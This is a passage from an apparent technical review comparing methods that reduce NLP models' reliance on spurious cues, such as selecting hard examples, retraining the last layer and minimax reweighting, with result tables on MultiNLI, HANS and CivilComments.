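Liu and colleagues used λ = 6 for both of their text datasets. On MultiNLI, the selection model got about 30% of the training examples wrong, so the errors' share was 1.8 / (1.8 + 0.7) = 72%. On CivilComments, it got about 11% wrong, which gives 0.66 / (0.66 + 0.89) = 43%. (Both error rates follow from the precision and recall that the paper reports for the worst group.)

Repetition weakens the cue less than one might expect from a share of 72%. In MultiNLI, where the cue is a negation word in the hypothesis, 76% of the hypotheses with such a word are contradictions. The selection model got only about 6% of those contradictions wrong, compared with 35% of the entailed pairs with a negation word and 67% of the neutral ones. After repetition, contradictions still make up about 53% of the hypotheses with a negation word, so the cue still predicts the right label more often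 than not.

On average across four datasets, worst-group accuracy rose by 16.2 points and average accuracy fell by 4.2 points. The table below includes CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which the label is whether the person has blond hair and the spurious cue is gender.

| Dataset | Average accuracy: ordinary → Just Train Twice | Change | Worst group: ordinary → Just Train Twice | Change |
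|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.3 → 93.3 | −4.0 | 72.6 → 86.7 | +14.1 |
| CelebA | 95.6 → 88.0 | −7.6 | 47.2 → 81.1 | +33.9 |
| MultiNLI | 82.4 → 78.6 | −3.8 | 67.9 → 72.6 | +4.7 |
| CivilComments | 92.6 → 91.1 | −1.5 | 57.4 → 69.3 | +11.9 |

Most of the headline figure comes from the image datasets, where the average gain was 24 points, compared with 8.3 on text. On MultiNLI, worst-group accuracy rose by less than 1.25 points for each point of average accuracy lost.

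Even the MultiNLI gain is in doubt. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar, 2023) lists a worst-group accuracy of 67.5% for Just Train Twice on that dataset, apparently from a later replication, compared with 67.4% for its own ordinary BERT.

The CivilComments gain looks more solid, but it probably has little to do with finding counterexamples. About 11% of the comments are toxic, and the selection model got about 95% of the toxic comments that mention a group wrong. It had learned little more than to answer "not toxic", so its errors were nearly all toxic comments, and repeating them six times did roughly what balancing the two labels would do. Harmless comments that mention a group are the counterexamples here, and they were almost absent from the error set. Liu and colleagues themselves note that simple label balancing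 matches group DRO on this dataset. (Group DRO trains a model to reduce its loss on whichever group is currently worst, and needs a group label for every training example.)

On Waterbirds, the mix of groups in the error set also mattered more than the particular examples. When the researchers swapped each error for a random image from the same group, worst-group accuracy fell by only 0.7 points. It fell by 6 points when they removed the waterbirds on water, which agree with the cue but have the rarer label. A search for hard examples can therefore help partly by correcting an imbalance between labels, which a developer can do directly, without a selection model.

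### The need for group labels

Just Train Twice uses group labels only for tuning. Liu and colleagues tuned λ and the length of the selection model's training, along with the usual settings such as the learning rate. They chose the combination with the highest worst-group accuracy on a validation set, which requires a group label for each validation example.

Choosing the settings by average validation accuracy instead lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA. Both results are below those of the ordinary models in the table, although those models were tuned with group labels. Average accuracy is a poor guide because it usually falls under the settings that help the worst group. The paper gives no such comparison for text.

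The method can work with few labels. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 86.9% with a tenth of the validation set (119 images), but dropped to 76.0% with half as many. On CelebA, 993 images were enough. Labelling a few hundred examples takes little work, but a developer has to identify the cue first, so the method is less useful for cues that no one has noticed.

### Weights that change during training

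Just Train Twice fixes its error set before the final model starts training. Korakakis and Vlachos (2023), in *Improving the robustness of NLI models with minimax training*, instead let a second, much smaller network set the weights and update them throughout. If f is the main model and g is the small network, the objective is

min over f, max over g: Σ g(xᵢ, yᵢ) × ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

The small network is trained to maximize the weighted loss, so it raises the weights of examples that the main model currently gets wrong. The main model is then trained to reduce the loss on them. Before this weighting begins, the main model trains normally for three epochs, because its losses are informative only once it has learned the cue. Korakakis and Vlachos also add a constant to every weight so that no easy example has a weight of zero.

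The comparison between this method and continued training on forgettable examples uses the published results of Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues. The table shows each method's change relative to its own ordinary BERT baseline.

| Method | MNLI | HANS | FEVER | Symmetric | QQP | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgettable examples, bag of words | −1.3 | +7.6 | +1.1 | +3.3 | −1.9 | +14.3 |
| Minimax weights | −0.8 | +10.2 | −0.3 | +7.4 | −2.9 | +17.7 |

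Minimax gained more on all three shortcut tests but lost less only on MNLI. Training for ten epochs may explain part of the difference, since longer training alone raises BERT's accuracy on HANS.

A variant without the added constant gives better evidence about easy examples, because it changes nothing else. Without the constant, the small network could reduce an example's weight to zero. In-distribution accuracy fell by a further 3.5 points on MNLI, 3.7 on FEVER and 4.1 on QQP, and accuracy on the shortcut tests fell by 0.8 to 2.9 points. Dropping the easy examples therefore brought no benefit, at least for a method that trains on its chosen weights for many epochs.

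Updating the error set more often does not always help. While training the final model on Waterbirds, Liu and colleagues recomputed the error set from that model's mistakes. Worst-group accuracy was 88.6% when they updated the set every 50 epochs and 77.1% when they updated it every 10.

Like other methods based on loss, minimax weighting can favour mislabelled examples. Oddly, the paper's sample of weighted examples includes the pair about the doctors and the lawyer as a low-weight "entailment" pair, although its premise does not entail its hypothesis.

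### Retraining only the last layer

In a classifier such as BERT, most of the network turns the input into a list of numbers, called features, and the final layer computes each label's score as a weighted sum of those features. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) introduced *deep feature reweighting*, which trains the whole network normally, then freezes all but the final layer and trains a new one on a small dataset in which all groups are equally common.

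The rationale is that ordinary training already teaches the network both the true feature and the cue, and that the final layer merely gives the cue too much weight. Suppose the network has one true feature and one cue, each worth +1 when it points to the right label and −1 when it points to the wrong one, and the final layer gives them weights of 1 and 2. The model classifies a cue-agreeing example correctly, with a score of 1 + 2 = 3, but gets a counterexample wrong, with a score of 1 − 2 = −1. If retraining changes the weights to 2 and 1, the counterexample scores 2 − 1 = 1 and the model gets it right, even though the features haven't changed.

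Nguyen, Zhang and Nguyen (*Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits*, 2022) developed a similar method at about the same time and tested it on text. They trained BERT on 70% of the training data without group labels, then used group DRO to retrain the last layer on the held-out 30% with group labels. For comparison, they also retrained the last layer on examples already used to train the network, and retrained the whole network on the held-out 30%.

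| Training | MultiNLI, average | MultiNLI, worst group | CivilComments, average | CivilComments, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.8% | 66.0% | 92.1% | 63.2% |
| Last layer, unseen examples | 80.0% | 77.9% | 89.7% | 68.6% |
| Last layer, examples already seen | 82.3% | 67.9% | 90.3% | 67.6% |
| Whole network, unseen examples | 80.8% | 75.1% | 90.4% | 69.1% |

On MultiNLI, nearly all of the gain depended on using unseen examples. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to memorisation: once the network has fitted a counterexample, the loss on that example is low and its features no longer resemble those of a new counterexample, so the last layer can learn little from it. This is a problem for retraining the last layer on forgettable examples, since the first-stage model has already been trained on all of them. A developer would need to hold back some data from the first stage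 and select hard examples from that.

Retraining only the last layer did slightly better than retraining the whole network on MultiNLI and no better on CivilComments, but it needed much less tuning. When the first stage used the full training set and retraining used half of the standard validation set, the drop in average accuracy on MultiNLI shrank to 1.4 points, while worst-group accuracy stayed at 77.4%.

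### Selection by disagreement

Those results depend on group labels for the retraining data. LaBonte and colleagues tried to replace the group labels with automatic selection. They selected up to 500 examples from a held-out set and trained the last layer further on them, balancing the classes.

They selected examples in two ways. Misclassification takes the held-out examples with the highest loss. Disagreement takes those on which two versions of the model differ most, such as the fully trained model and a copy saved early in training. The toy case above shows why disagreement can find counterexamples. If one version has weights of 1 and 2 and the other has 2 and 1, both give a cue-agreeing example a score of 3, but they give a counterexample −1 and 1. This works whichever version relies more on the cue, as long as they rely on it to different degrees. The paper proves this for a simple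 model in which both versions have the same features and the weights of the true feature and the cue add up to the same total.

Selecting examples by disagreement also requires no correct labels, so a developer needs to label only the selected examples. The table gives worst-group accuracy, averaged over three runs.

| Data for retraining the last layer | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training, labels balanced) | 69.2% | 61.4% |
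| Whole held-out set, labels balanced | 64.7% | 80.4% |
| Random examples | 65.0% | 80.5% |
| Misclassified by the full model | 72.2% | 62.7% |
| Misclassified by the early model | 73.3% | 65.8% |
| Disagreement between full and early models | 70.7% | 79.1% |
| Whole held-out set, groups balanced | 70.8% | 81.8% |

Selecting examples by misclassification did best on MultiNLI, slightly ahead of even the group-balanced set, but on CivilComments it did far worse than choosing examples at random. Selecting by disagreement did respectably on both, which is why LaBonte and colleagues prefer it, but it did not beat random selection on CivilComments. Balancing the labels seems to account for nearly all of the improvement on CivilComments, since retraining on the whole held-out set without it gave only 57.6%. This fits the evidence that Just Train Twice also improved results on CivilComments mainly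 by repeating toxic comments.

The paper offers two explanations for why misclassification did so badly on CivilComments. One is that worst-group accuracy falls as training continues on this dataset, so an early model's errors don't predict the final model's weaknesses well. But selecting the fully trained model's errors worked no better. The other is that the selected examples were too hard to learn without changing the features. After retraining, the model got about 1% or less of them right. But it got almost none of the selected examples right on MultiNLI either, and misclassification was the best method there.

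Toxic comments that mention a group made up 51% of the examples misclassified by the full model, compared with 24% of those chosen by disagreement and 7% of the held-out set, so a shortage of examples from the worst group cannot be the reason. The likelier problem is the kind of example selected. Choosing the examples with the highest loss favours extreme and mislabelled comments, and Dharmasiri and colleagues had found that BERT learned toxicity backwards from the hardest CivilComments examples. Disagreement favours uncertain examples and can leave out mislabelled ones, because two versions of a model can both confidently predict the correct label.

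When examples were selected by disagreement, average accuracy fell by 0.6 points on MultiNLI and 4.3 on CivilComments. LaBonte and colleagues still used group labels to choose the number of examples and the learning rate, so selection by disagreement reduces the need for group labels but does not remove it. Their simplest method uses no group labels. It holds back 5% of the training data and retrains the last layer on that portion with balanced labels and fixed settings. With this method, worst-group accuracy rose from 60.2% to 80.7% on CivilComments but fell from 67.4% to 64.4% on MultiNLI, where the labels were already balanced.

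### Comparing the methods

Most of these scores cannot be compared directly with the HANS results for continued training. Worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI tests reliance on negation words in ordinary test pairs, while HANS tests reliance on word overlap in templated sentences. HANS accuracy is also an average over entailed and non-entailed pairs rather than the score of the worst group, so it can rise by much less than accuracy on the worse half, as it did for Rajaee and colleagues. A gain of 4.7 points in worst-group accuracy could therefore be a larger or smaller improvement than a gain of 7.6 points on HANS.

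Worst-group scores on CivilComments are not always comparable. Liu and colleagues and Nguyen and colleagues report the worst of 16 overlapping groups, such as toxic comments that mention Muslims. LaBonte and colleagues merge all identity mentions into one category, which leaves four groups. Merging averages the weakest categories with the others, so their 79.1% does not show that selecting examples by disagreement works better than Just Train Twice, which scored 69.3%.

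A fairer comparison comes from Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2025), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning*, who ran several methods on the smaller BERT with five runs each. They also introduced a method of their own, InterpoLated Learning. It treats the examples that a small model gets wrong as hard. Whenever the main model trains on an easy example, the method mixes in the features of a random hard example with the same label:

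z = (1 − λ) × features(easy) + λ × features(hard)

Here λ is a random number between 0 and 0.5, so on average a quarter of the mixture comes from the hard example. The cue then predicts the label less reliably, even on easy examples, and the model does not have to train on the hard examples more often.

| Method | MNLI | HANS | FEVER | Symmetric | QQP | PAWS | CivilComments, average | CivilComments, minority |
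|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.9 | 62.4 | 88.4 | 55.9 | 90.2 | 33.8 | 85.2 | 63.5 |
| Just Train Twice | 84.1 | 71.8 | 87.1 | 62.3 | 89.3 | 52.5 | 83.9 | 69.9 |
| Last-layer retraining | 84.4 | 72.3 | 87.2 | 62.7 | 89.4 | 53.5 | 83.7 | 69.8 |
| Minimax weights | 83.5 | 72.4 | 85.3 | 62.6 | 87.9 | 53.8 | 83.2 | 68.4 |
| InterpoLated Learning | 84.6 | 75.6 | 87.8 | 68.7 | 89.8 | 56.9 | 84.7 | 73.9 |

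The three older methods are within 1.5 points of each other on every shortcut test and on the CivilComments minority groups, which is too close to rank them. They differ more on FEVER and QQP, where minimax weighting lost 3.1 and 2.3 points, while last-layer retraining lost 1.2 and 0.8. Last-layer retraining also took no longer than ordinary training on MNLI (four hours), while minimax took five hours and Just Train Twice took eight. But it used group information, which minimax did not.

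The last-layer result on HANS is also relevant to whether retraining teaches a model to distinguish entailed from non-entailed pairs or only shifts its threshold. Training a new final layer on frozen features gained 9.9 points, about as much as methods that retrain the whole network, so ordinary BERT's features must already have contained the information needed for a gain of that size.

InterpoLated Learning had the highest score on all three shortcut tests and lost at most 0.6 points in distribution. Its 3.2-point lead over minimax on HANS is too large to be explained by variation between runs. But researchers usually tune their own method more carefully than its rivals, so an independent replication would be stronger evidence than the size of the lead. On PAWS, it still scored lower than a program that always answers "not a paraphrase" would.

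The choice of selection model made little difference with this method. HANS accuracy was between 74.8% and 75.6% with selection models ranging from a tiny BERT to the larger BERT, and 75.3% when the main model used its own errors after two epochs. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues found a clearer advantage for weak selection models. The results may differ because a mislabelled example does less damage as a small part of a mixture than as a separate training example.

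Two of the supporting analyses should be read with caution. The first adds wrong labels to 5% of the training data and finds InterpoLated Learning far more resistant to them than the other methods. But ordinary BERT's average accuracy on CivilComments drops from 85.2% to 44.3%, which is worse than random guessing, and so little noise would not normally cause such a drop. The second analysis measures how easily the cues can be read from each model's features, and reports that Just Train Twice makes them easier to read than ordinary training does. But the three scores and error margins for Just Train Twice are identical to those for product-of-experts, so one set may be a copying error.

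Korakakis and colleagues did not test continued training on forgettable examples, so we can only rank it against these methods by comparing across studies. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues' second stage lost more on MNLI and QQP than Just Train Twice did here, and gained less on HANS and PAWS. That difference favours keeping the easy examples in the training data, as does the minimax experiment without the added constant. The FEVER results favour continued training instead, since it raised in-distribution accuracy there, while all four methods in the 2025 comparison lowered it.

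## When the gains fail to carry over to other tests

Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues also tested their retrained MNLI model on the stress tests, Adversarial NLI and MNLI-hard, and found no improvement on any of them. The second stage of training had used the same bag-of-words subset that raised accuracy on HANS. The stress tests mostly alter ordinary MNLI pairs in ways that would not confuse a careful reader. Adversarial NLI consists of inference examples that people wrote to fool strong models. MNLI-hard is the part of MNLI's held-out data that a simple classifier gets wrong when it sees only the hypothesis.

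A shifted threshold, which probably accounts for most of the gain on HANS, would explain some of this. It makes BERT less likely to answer "entailment", which helps only on tests where the model gives that answer too often. One of the stress tests, as McCoy and colleagues describe it, adds "and true is true" to each hypothesis, which lowers the word overlap without changing the label. A model that relies on overlap will then tend to make the opposite error and miss entailed pairs. The second stage made BERT 2.6 points worse on entailed MNLI pairs with below-average overlap, so it would probably not help on this stress test, even though HANS also tests reliance on overlap.

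### Matching the selection model to the cue

Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues then trained a selection model suited to MNLI-hard, a BiLSTM that saw only the hypotheses, and used its forgettable examples for BERT's second stage of training. BERT's accuracy on the test rose from 76.5% to 78.0%, averaged over five runs.

A model given only the hypothesis cannot use word overlap between the premise and hypothesis. The examples it gets wrong or forgets are those whose hypothesis is misleading or uninformative about the label. MNLI-hard is defined in roughly the same way, so the second stage trained BERT on the training examples most similar to MNLI-hard.

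The bag-of-words model's subset may not work as well, even though that model also sees the hypothesis. Suppose that word overlap points to the right label on 90% of examples, a cue in the hypothesis does so on 80%, and the two err independently. A selection model that follows overlap whenever the cues disagree gets 10% of the examples wrong. The hypothesis cue is still right on 80% of those examples, as in the full data. Training on them therefore pushes the main model away from overlap but not away from the hypothesis cue.

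In the real subset, negation words were no longer linked with contradiction, so the bag-of-words model must have picked up some hypothesis cues. But other features of a hypothesis, such as its length, can also predict its label, and those correlations may have remained in the subset.

Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues conclude that simple selection models capture strong cues like word overlap well, but that weaker cues need a selection model designed for them. Someone then has to suspect the cue first, which gives up part of the method's main advantage. The suspicion can be quite vague, though. A developer can build the hypothesis-only model by suspecting that the hypotheses alone help predict the label, without knowing which words do.

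*An Empirical Study on Model-agnostic Debiasing Strategies* (2020) treated word overlap, length mismatch and cues in one half of the sentence pair as three separate problems, and similarly found that a remedy for one known cue may not produce a generally robust model. Most published gains involve word overlap. Rajaee and colleagues note that HANS is arguably the most widely used test of its kind, and word overlap is a main target of most remedies.

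### Switching to another cue

A remedy for one spurious cue can also make a model rely more on another that the remedy doesn't target. Ravichander, Stacey and Rei (2023), in *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?*, planted two cues in each of six small datasets. They trained BERT to rely less on one cue without targeting the other.

In the synonym task, for example, the premise is "What the group hate most is the sickness", and the model has to decide whether it entails the same sentence with "illness" in place of "sickness". The targeted cue is a change of verb, where "like" goes with entailment and "love" with non-entailment. The hidden cue is an opening phrase such as "What we think", which is the same in both sentences when the label is entailment and differs otherwise. Three of the other tasks use pairs of number sequences, which pretraining probably did not prepare BERT for.

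The table shows how often BERT's answers agreed with each cue. If a cue had no influence, the answers would agree with it about 50% of the time. The last column gives accuracy on examples that contain neither cue.

| Task | Targeted cue, ordinary → reweighting | Hidden cue, ordinary | Hidden cue, reweighting | Hidden cue, product-of-experts | Hidden cue, confidence regularisation | Accuracy without cues, ordinary → reweighting |
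|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger first number | 98.6 → 50.1 | 53.4 | 59.0 | 60.3 | 58.7 | 94.5 → 94.0 |
| Larger sum | 97.8 → 49.9 | 60.6 | 90.4 | 62.7 | 56.3 | 83.0 → 80.1 |
| Divisibility | 97.9 → 50.1 | 68.7 | 99.5 | 99.2 | 76.0 | 49.9 → 49.9 |
| Synonyms | 90.2 → 48.6 | 75.0 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 82.5 | 67.6 → 67.1 |
| "And" and "or" | 84.7 → 49.2 | 63.7 | 90.4 | 74.6 | 62.7 | 100.0 → 99.7 |
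| Common sense | 92.4 → 47.4 | 72.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 65.2 | 50.2 → 51.1 |

Reweighting and product-of-experts almost eliminated reliance on the targeted cue, but both increased reliance on the hidden cue in all six tasks. Confidence regularisation increased reliance on the hidden cue in three tasks and reduced it in the other three. In several tasks it also left more reliance on the targeted cue, so the model had less to shift to the hidden one.

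Reweighting examples to remove one spurious cue can leave a second, hidden cue intact. Each example's weight is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability that a model using only the targeted cue gives to the correct label. If the targeted cue is right on 90% of the examples that contain it, p is 0.9 when the cue is right and 0.1 when it is wrong. The examples that agree with the cue then have a total weight of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the counterexamples have the same total, 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so the targeted cue no longer predicts the label. The hidden cue is independent of the targeted one, so it remains as predictive as before and is now the easiest feature for the model to use.

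When the task itself was too hard for BERT, as with divisibility and common sense, the model had little besides the cues to base its answers on. But it also relied on the hidden cue in the "and"/"or" task, which BERT could solve. After reweighting, the model got 99.7% of the examples without cues right, yet when the hidden cue was present, its answers agreed with that cue 90.4% of the time. A test without the hidden cue would not have revealed this reliance.

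Ravichander and colleagues did not test a second stage of training on selected examples. The same thing could happen in that stage, since an independent cue can still predict the label in a subset chosen to contradict another cue. Using a selection model that relies on both cues would reduce this risk somewhat, because its errors would include more examples on which both are wrong. The planted cues were artificial, and natural cues often occur together, so the size of the effect on MNLI could be quite different.

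Attempts to remove social stereotypes from language models have also had side effects. In *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025), methods aimed at racial bias lowered a score that combines language ability and lack of stereotyping by 1.70 points on race and 3.20 on professions. The parallel is loose, because those methods do not correct for a cue in labelled training data.

### Useful information in easy examples

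An example that agrees with a cue can still teach the model something else. "The committee rejected the plan after a long debate" entails "The committee rejected the plan", as the overlap cue predicts. The model can also learn from this pair that a sentence usually stays true when a phrase about time is dropped. Remedies that give less weight to such examples assume that the main model would have relied only on the cue when learning from them.

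Amirkhani and Pilehvar (2021), in *Don't Discard All the Biased Instances*, tested this assumption on MNLI and FEVER. They took the held-out examples that both BERT and a limited model classified correctly, and compared the words that each model relied on. One limited model saw only the hypothesis or claim, and the other was a very small BERT. To measure how much a word mattered, they deleted it and recorded the change in the model's score for the correct label:

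effect of a word = score with the word − score without it

This gives each model a list of effects for every example. The researchers compared the two lists by cosine similarity, which is 1 when they are proportional. Suppose the effects of "he", "never" and "worked" are 0, 3 and 0.5 for the limited model and 0.2, 1.5 and 2 for BERT. The similarity is about 0.72, because the limited model depends almost entirely on "never" while BERT also uses "worked". Two people judged 1,000 examples by eye to set the cut-off between similar and different, and their judgements closely matched the similarity scores.

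BERT used different evidence from the limited model on about a third of these examples in three of the four comparisons, and on close to half in the fourth (the small BERT on FEVER). On MNLI, the examples where the evidence differed made up between 18% and 20% of all held-out examples. In FEVER, differences were most common for "supports" examples and least common for "refutes" examples, where BERT tended to use the same words as the limited model. Amirkhani and Pilehvar therefore suggest taking the label into account when reducing an example's weight.

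They did not retrain BERT with the affected examples restored, so the study does not show how much the waste lowers accuracy. They also point out that BERT may have been using a different cue on those examples rather than reasoning properly. The concern is weaker for a second stage, because the model has already trained on the full set, but it can still forget some of what it learned. Forgetting could explain why BERT lost 4.8 points on entailed MNLI pairs with high overlap, but so could a shifted threshold.

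### Transfer between related counterexamples

Tu and colleagues removed counterexamples from MNLI and showed how much HANS accuracy depends on them. Selection can only find examples that the training set contains, and MNLI has few clear counterexamples. Among pairs whose hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise, McCoy and colleagues found 72 that contradict the cue and 1,274 that support it. Among pairs whose hypothesis is a complete clause of the premise, they found 58 that contradict it and 1,004 that support it. Excluding pairs that a crude rule about negation can explain, MNLI has 128 contradicting pairs in total, an average of fewer than nine for each of the 15 kinds of non-entailed pair in HANS.

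To test the effect of plentiful counterexamples, McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 new pairs to MNLI, about 8% of its size. The pairs came from the same 30 templates as HANS, but none appeared in HANS itself. BERT's accuracy rose to 100% on every part of HANS, and its MNLI accuracy went from 84.1% to 84.4%.

BERT could have reached 100% by memorising the templates. To check, McCoy and colleagues ran five more experiments. In each, they left six of the 30 kinds of sentence pair out of the added training examples, then tested the model on those six. In six cases, both the entailed and non-entailed versions of a sentence pattern were left out, which makes it possible to tell whether the model distinguishes between them or just favours one label.

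| Pattern missing from training | Not entailed, ordinary BERT | Not entailed, after training | Entailed, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase after a noun ("behind the manager") | 25% | 97% | 100% |
| Relative clause ("who the tourists saw") | 18% | 84% | 100% |
| Adverb ("probably", "certainly") | 8% | 84% | 96% |
| Clause after a verb ("said that", "remembered that") | 22% | 98% | 43% |
| Clause introduced by "unless" or "because" | 50% | 100% | 3% |
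| Main clause next to such a clause | 0% | 17% | 97% |

The top three rows show good transfer. For instance, BERT learned that "Certainly the lawyers advised the manager" entails that the lawyers advised the manager, and that the same sentence with "probably" does not. It answered "not entailed" for nearly everything in the "unless" and "because" row, and "entailed" for nearly everything in the last row.

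Passive sentences caused a worse failure. In one experiment, the added training examples included passive premises only in non-entailed pairs, and BERT's accuracy on entailed passives fell from 100% to 0%. BERT had apparently learned a new spurious cue from the corrective data, that a passive premise means "not entailed".

On missing patterns, the retrained model averaged about 56% accuracy across the 15 kinds of non-entailed pair, compared with 12% for ordinary BERT. On the entailed kinds, accuracy fell from about 97% to 73%. Overall accuracy therefore rose only from about 55% to 64%, far below the 100% that BERT reached when no pattern was missing.

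The full additions also helped somewhat on an outside test of comparisons, such as whether a cat is nastier than a dog. The sentences in each pair share many words, but they use different vocabulary from HANS and a sentence pattern that HANS lacks. Accuracy on non-entailed pairs rose from 28% to 73% for short pairs, but only from 26% to 33% for long ones. McCoy and colleagues suspect that the difference is due to sentence length, since most HANS sentences are short.

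These experiments added new data to ordinary training and had no second stage. They still suggest a limit on what a second stage can do, because a subset of MNLI would have far fewer examples of each pattern than the 1,000 that McCoy and colleagues supplied. However, natural examples are more varied than templated ones, so they may transfer better. The examples would also have to be good ones, since less biased subsets do not always produce more robust models.

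### Several cues at once in image models

Real datasets usually contain more than one cue, and the best controlled evidence on this comes from images. In *An Investigation of Critical Issues in Bias Mitigation Techniques*, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2021) compared seven remedies on image classification and visual question answering, where a model answers questions about pictures. In their Biased MNIST dataset, the task is to recognise a handwritten digit in one cell of a three-by-three grid. Seven features, including the digit's colour, its position and the shapes in the other cells, each point to the right digit 70% of the time.

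Five of the seven remedies need labels for the cue, but Learning from Failure and spectral decoupling do not. Learning from Failure trains one model to exaggerate whatever cues it finds and gives more weight to the examples that this model gets wrong, so it is the closest of the seven to selecting hard examples. Spectral decoupling penalises extreme outputs so that one dominant feature does not keep the model from learning the others. The table gives accuracy averaged over groups for some of the methods. GQA is the question-answering dataset.

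| Method | Needs cue labels | CelebA | Biased MNIST | GQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 80.3% | 42.0% | 44.8% |
| Group DRO | Yes | 88.5% | 27.2% | 26.4% |
| Heavier weights for small groups | Yes | 87.4% | 30.1% | 30.0% |
| Learning from Failure | No | 77.8% | 56.6% | 45.1% |
| Spectral decoupling | No | 88.6% | 41.3% | 46.9% |

Group DRO did well on CelebA, which has one labelled cue and four groups, but far worse than ordinary training on Biased MNIST and GQA. On Biased MNIST, models trained with methods such as group DRO relied less on whichever cue was labelled but still exploited the unlabelled ones. Labelling more cues did not solve the problem, because all seven together define ten million groups, most of which have no training examples. On GQA, group DRO scored 46.9% when the researchers divided the data into two groups and 10.8% when they used 115. *Subgroups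 Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* likewise found that some choices of groups lead to worse results than using no remedy.

Learning from Failure gained 14.6 points on Biased MNIST but lost 2.5 on CelebA. The gain is encouraging for methods that find hard examples without knowing the cue, but success on one dataset does not guarantee success on another.

The results also depended on the data used for tuning. Shrestha and colleagues scored each candidate model with

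Acc(α) = Σ p_g^α × Acc_g / Σ p_g^α

where p_g is group g's share of the training data and Acc_g is the model's accuracy on that group. With α = 1, each group counts in proportion to its size, and with α = 0 all groups count equally. Suppose that one group makes up 95% of the data and the other 5%. A model that scores 95% and 50% on them has a weighted accuracy of 92.8% at α = 1 and 72.5% at α = 0. A model that scores 88% and 80% gets 87.6% and 84%. A developer would keep the first model with one tuning set and the second with the other.

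On CelebA, changing α greatly affected several methods' accuracy on blond men, the rarest group. The methods that varied least did not improve on ordinary training. Shrestha and colleagues also could not reproduce the published results for Learning from Failure with its usual setting, which gave 86% accuracy on the rarest group but low accuracy on the others.

### Held-out cues in consistency training

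*Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, October 2026) tested transfer to new cues in current kinds of language model. It studied cues in the prompt, such as a user writing "I believe the answer is B" before a multiple-choice question. It used a different training method, consistency training, which teaches a model to give the same answer with and without the cue. This method does not select hard examples or need counterexamples.

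Gupta and colleagues trained models with 2 and 8 billion parameters on 1,213 questions that each included a suggested answer as the cue. They compared four versions of the method, testing the models on new questions with that cue and with five others, including a planted earlier answer and a distracting argument. To measure reliance, they took the questions a model got right without a cue and counted how often a cue toward a wrong answer made it switch to that answer.

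All four versions made both models follow the trained cue less, but the effect on the five new cues was weaker. On the larger model, training on the model's own uncued answers reduced how often it followed the new cues by only 0.05 percentage points. The reinforcement learning version transferred best, but on the smaller model much of its advantage came from a tendency to answer D, which the model did on 54% of questions without a cue. A model that favours one letter is less likely to follow cues that suggest other letters. After the researchers adjusted for this, the reinforcement learning version did about as well on new cues as the version trained on uncued answers.

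Correct suggestions lost about as much influence as wrong ones. The effect also depended on the cue's position. The original training always put the cue before the question, and two of the versions reduced cue following by less than a tenth when the cue came at the end of the prompt. Training with the cue in four different positions made the version based on uncued answers also work when the cue came at the end, but on the larger model it halved the benefit when the cue came at the start.

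The results are only indirect evidence about retraining with counterexamples, but they show that a model can stop following a cue in the form used in training and still follow related cues. They also show how a general preference for certain answers can look like resistance to a cue.

### Tests needed for a claim of general robustness

A study that claims general robustness should include shortcut tests for several different cues, at least one of which played no part in choosing the selection model or its settings. For MNLI, researchers could use HANS to make those choices and then run MNLI-hard once. Gupta and colleagues recommend stating whether "held-out" means new questions or new kinds of cue, since a model can pass the first test and fail the second. Shrestha and colleagues ask researchers to disclose whether they tuned on the test distribution and to report how the results change with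 other tuning sets.

For each cue and label, the study should report accuracy separately on counterexamples and on examples that agree with the cue. It should include both kinds of counterexample, such as entailed pairs with low overlap and non-entailed pairs with high overlap. A model that has only learned to give one answer less often will improve on one kind and get worse on the other. The control should be a random subset with the same mix of labels as the selected examples.

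Existing tests cannot cover cues that nobody has noticed, but researchers could partly fill this gap by planting a cue of their own. They could add a meaningless phrase to some of the training pairs, make it agree with the label 90% of the time, and keep it secret from whoever chooses the selection model. They would then measure how often the phrase leads the model to a wrong answer after the first stage and after the second. If that rate rises while the HANS score improves, the model has come to rely less on word overlap and more on the phrase.

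## Selecting hard examples when fine-tuning large generative models

Unlike BERT, which needs fine-tuning before it can classify sentence pairs, a large generative model can do the task from written instructions, often with a few worked examples in the prompt (few-shot prompting). Fine-tuning still raises its in-distribution accuracy, but can also damage its existing abilities. Selecting hard examples is partly an attempt to limit that damage, and the model without fine-tuning becomes a baseline that the fine-tuned model should outperform.

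### Accuracy lost through fine-tuning

Utama, Moosavi and colleagues (2021) reported an early sign of the problem in *Avoiding Inference Heuristics in Few-shot Prompt-based Finetuning*. They gave RoBERTa-large a premise and a hypothesis separated by a blank, which it filled with "yes", "maybe" or "no". Without fine-tuning, the model scored 51.1% on MNLI and 62.6% on HANS. Fine-tuning on 512 examples per label raised MNLI accuracy to 84.3% but lowered HANS accuracy to 54.8%. Fine-tuning on QQP lowered the PAWS score from 51.8 to 29.6. The original model was not good at either task, but a small amount of ordinary data was enough to teach it to rely on word overlap.

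Part of the loss was avoidable. Utama and colleagues added a penalty for moving the weights away from their pretrained values:

loss = α × (usual loss) + (1 − α) × (λ/2) × Σ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θᵢ is a weight, θᵢ* is its pretrained value, λ sets the strength of the penalty and α balances the two terms. With the penalty, the model scored 60.2% on HANS, recovering 5.4 points, and 82.7% on MNLI, a loss of 1.6 points.

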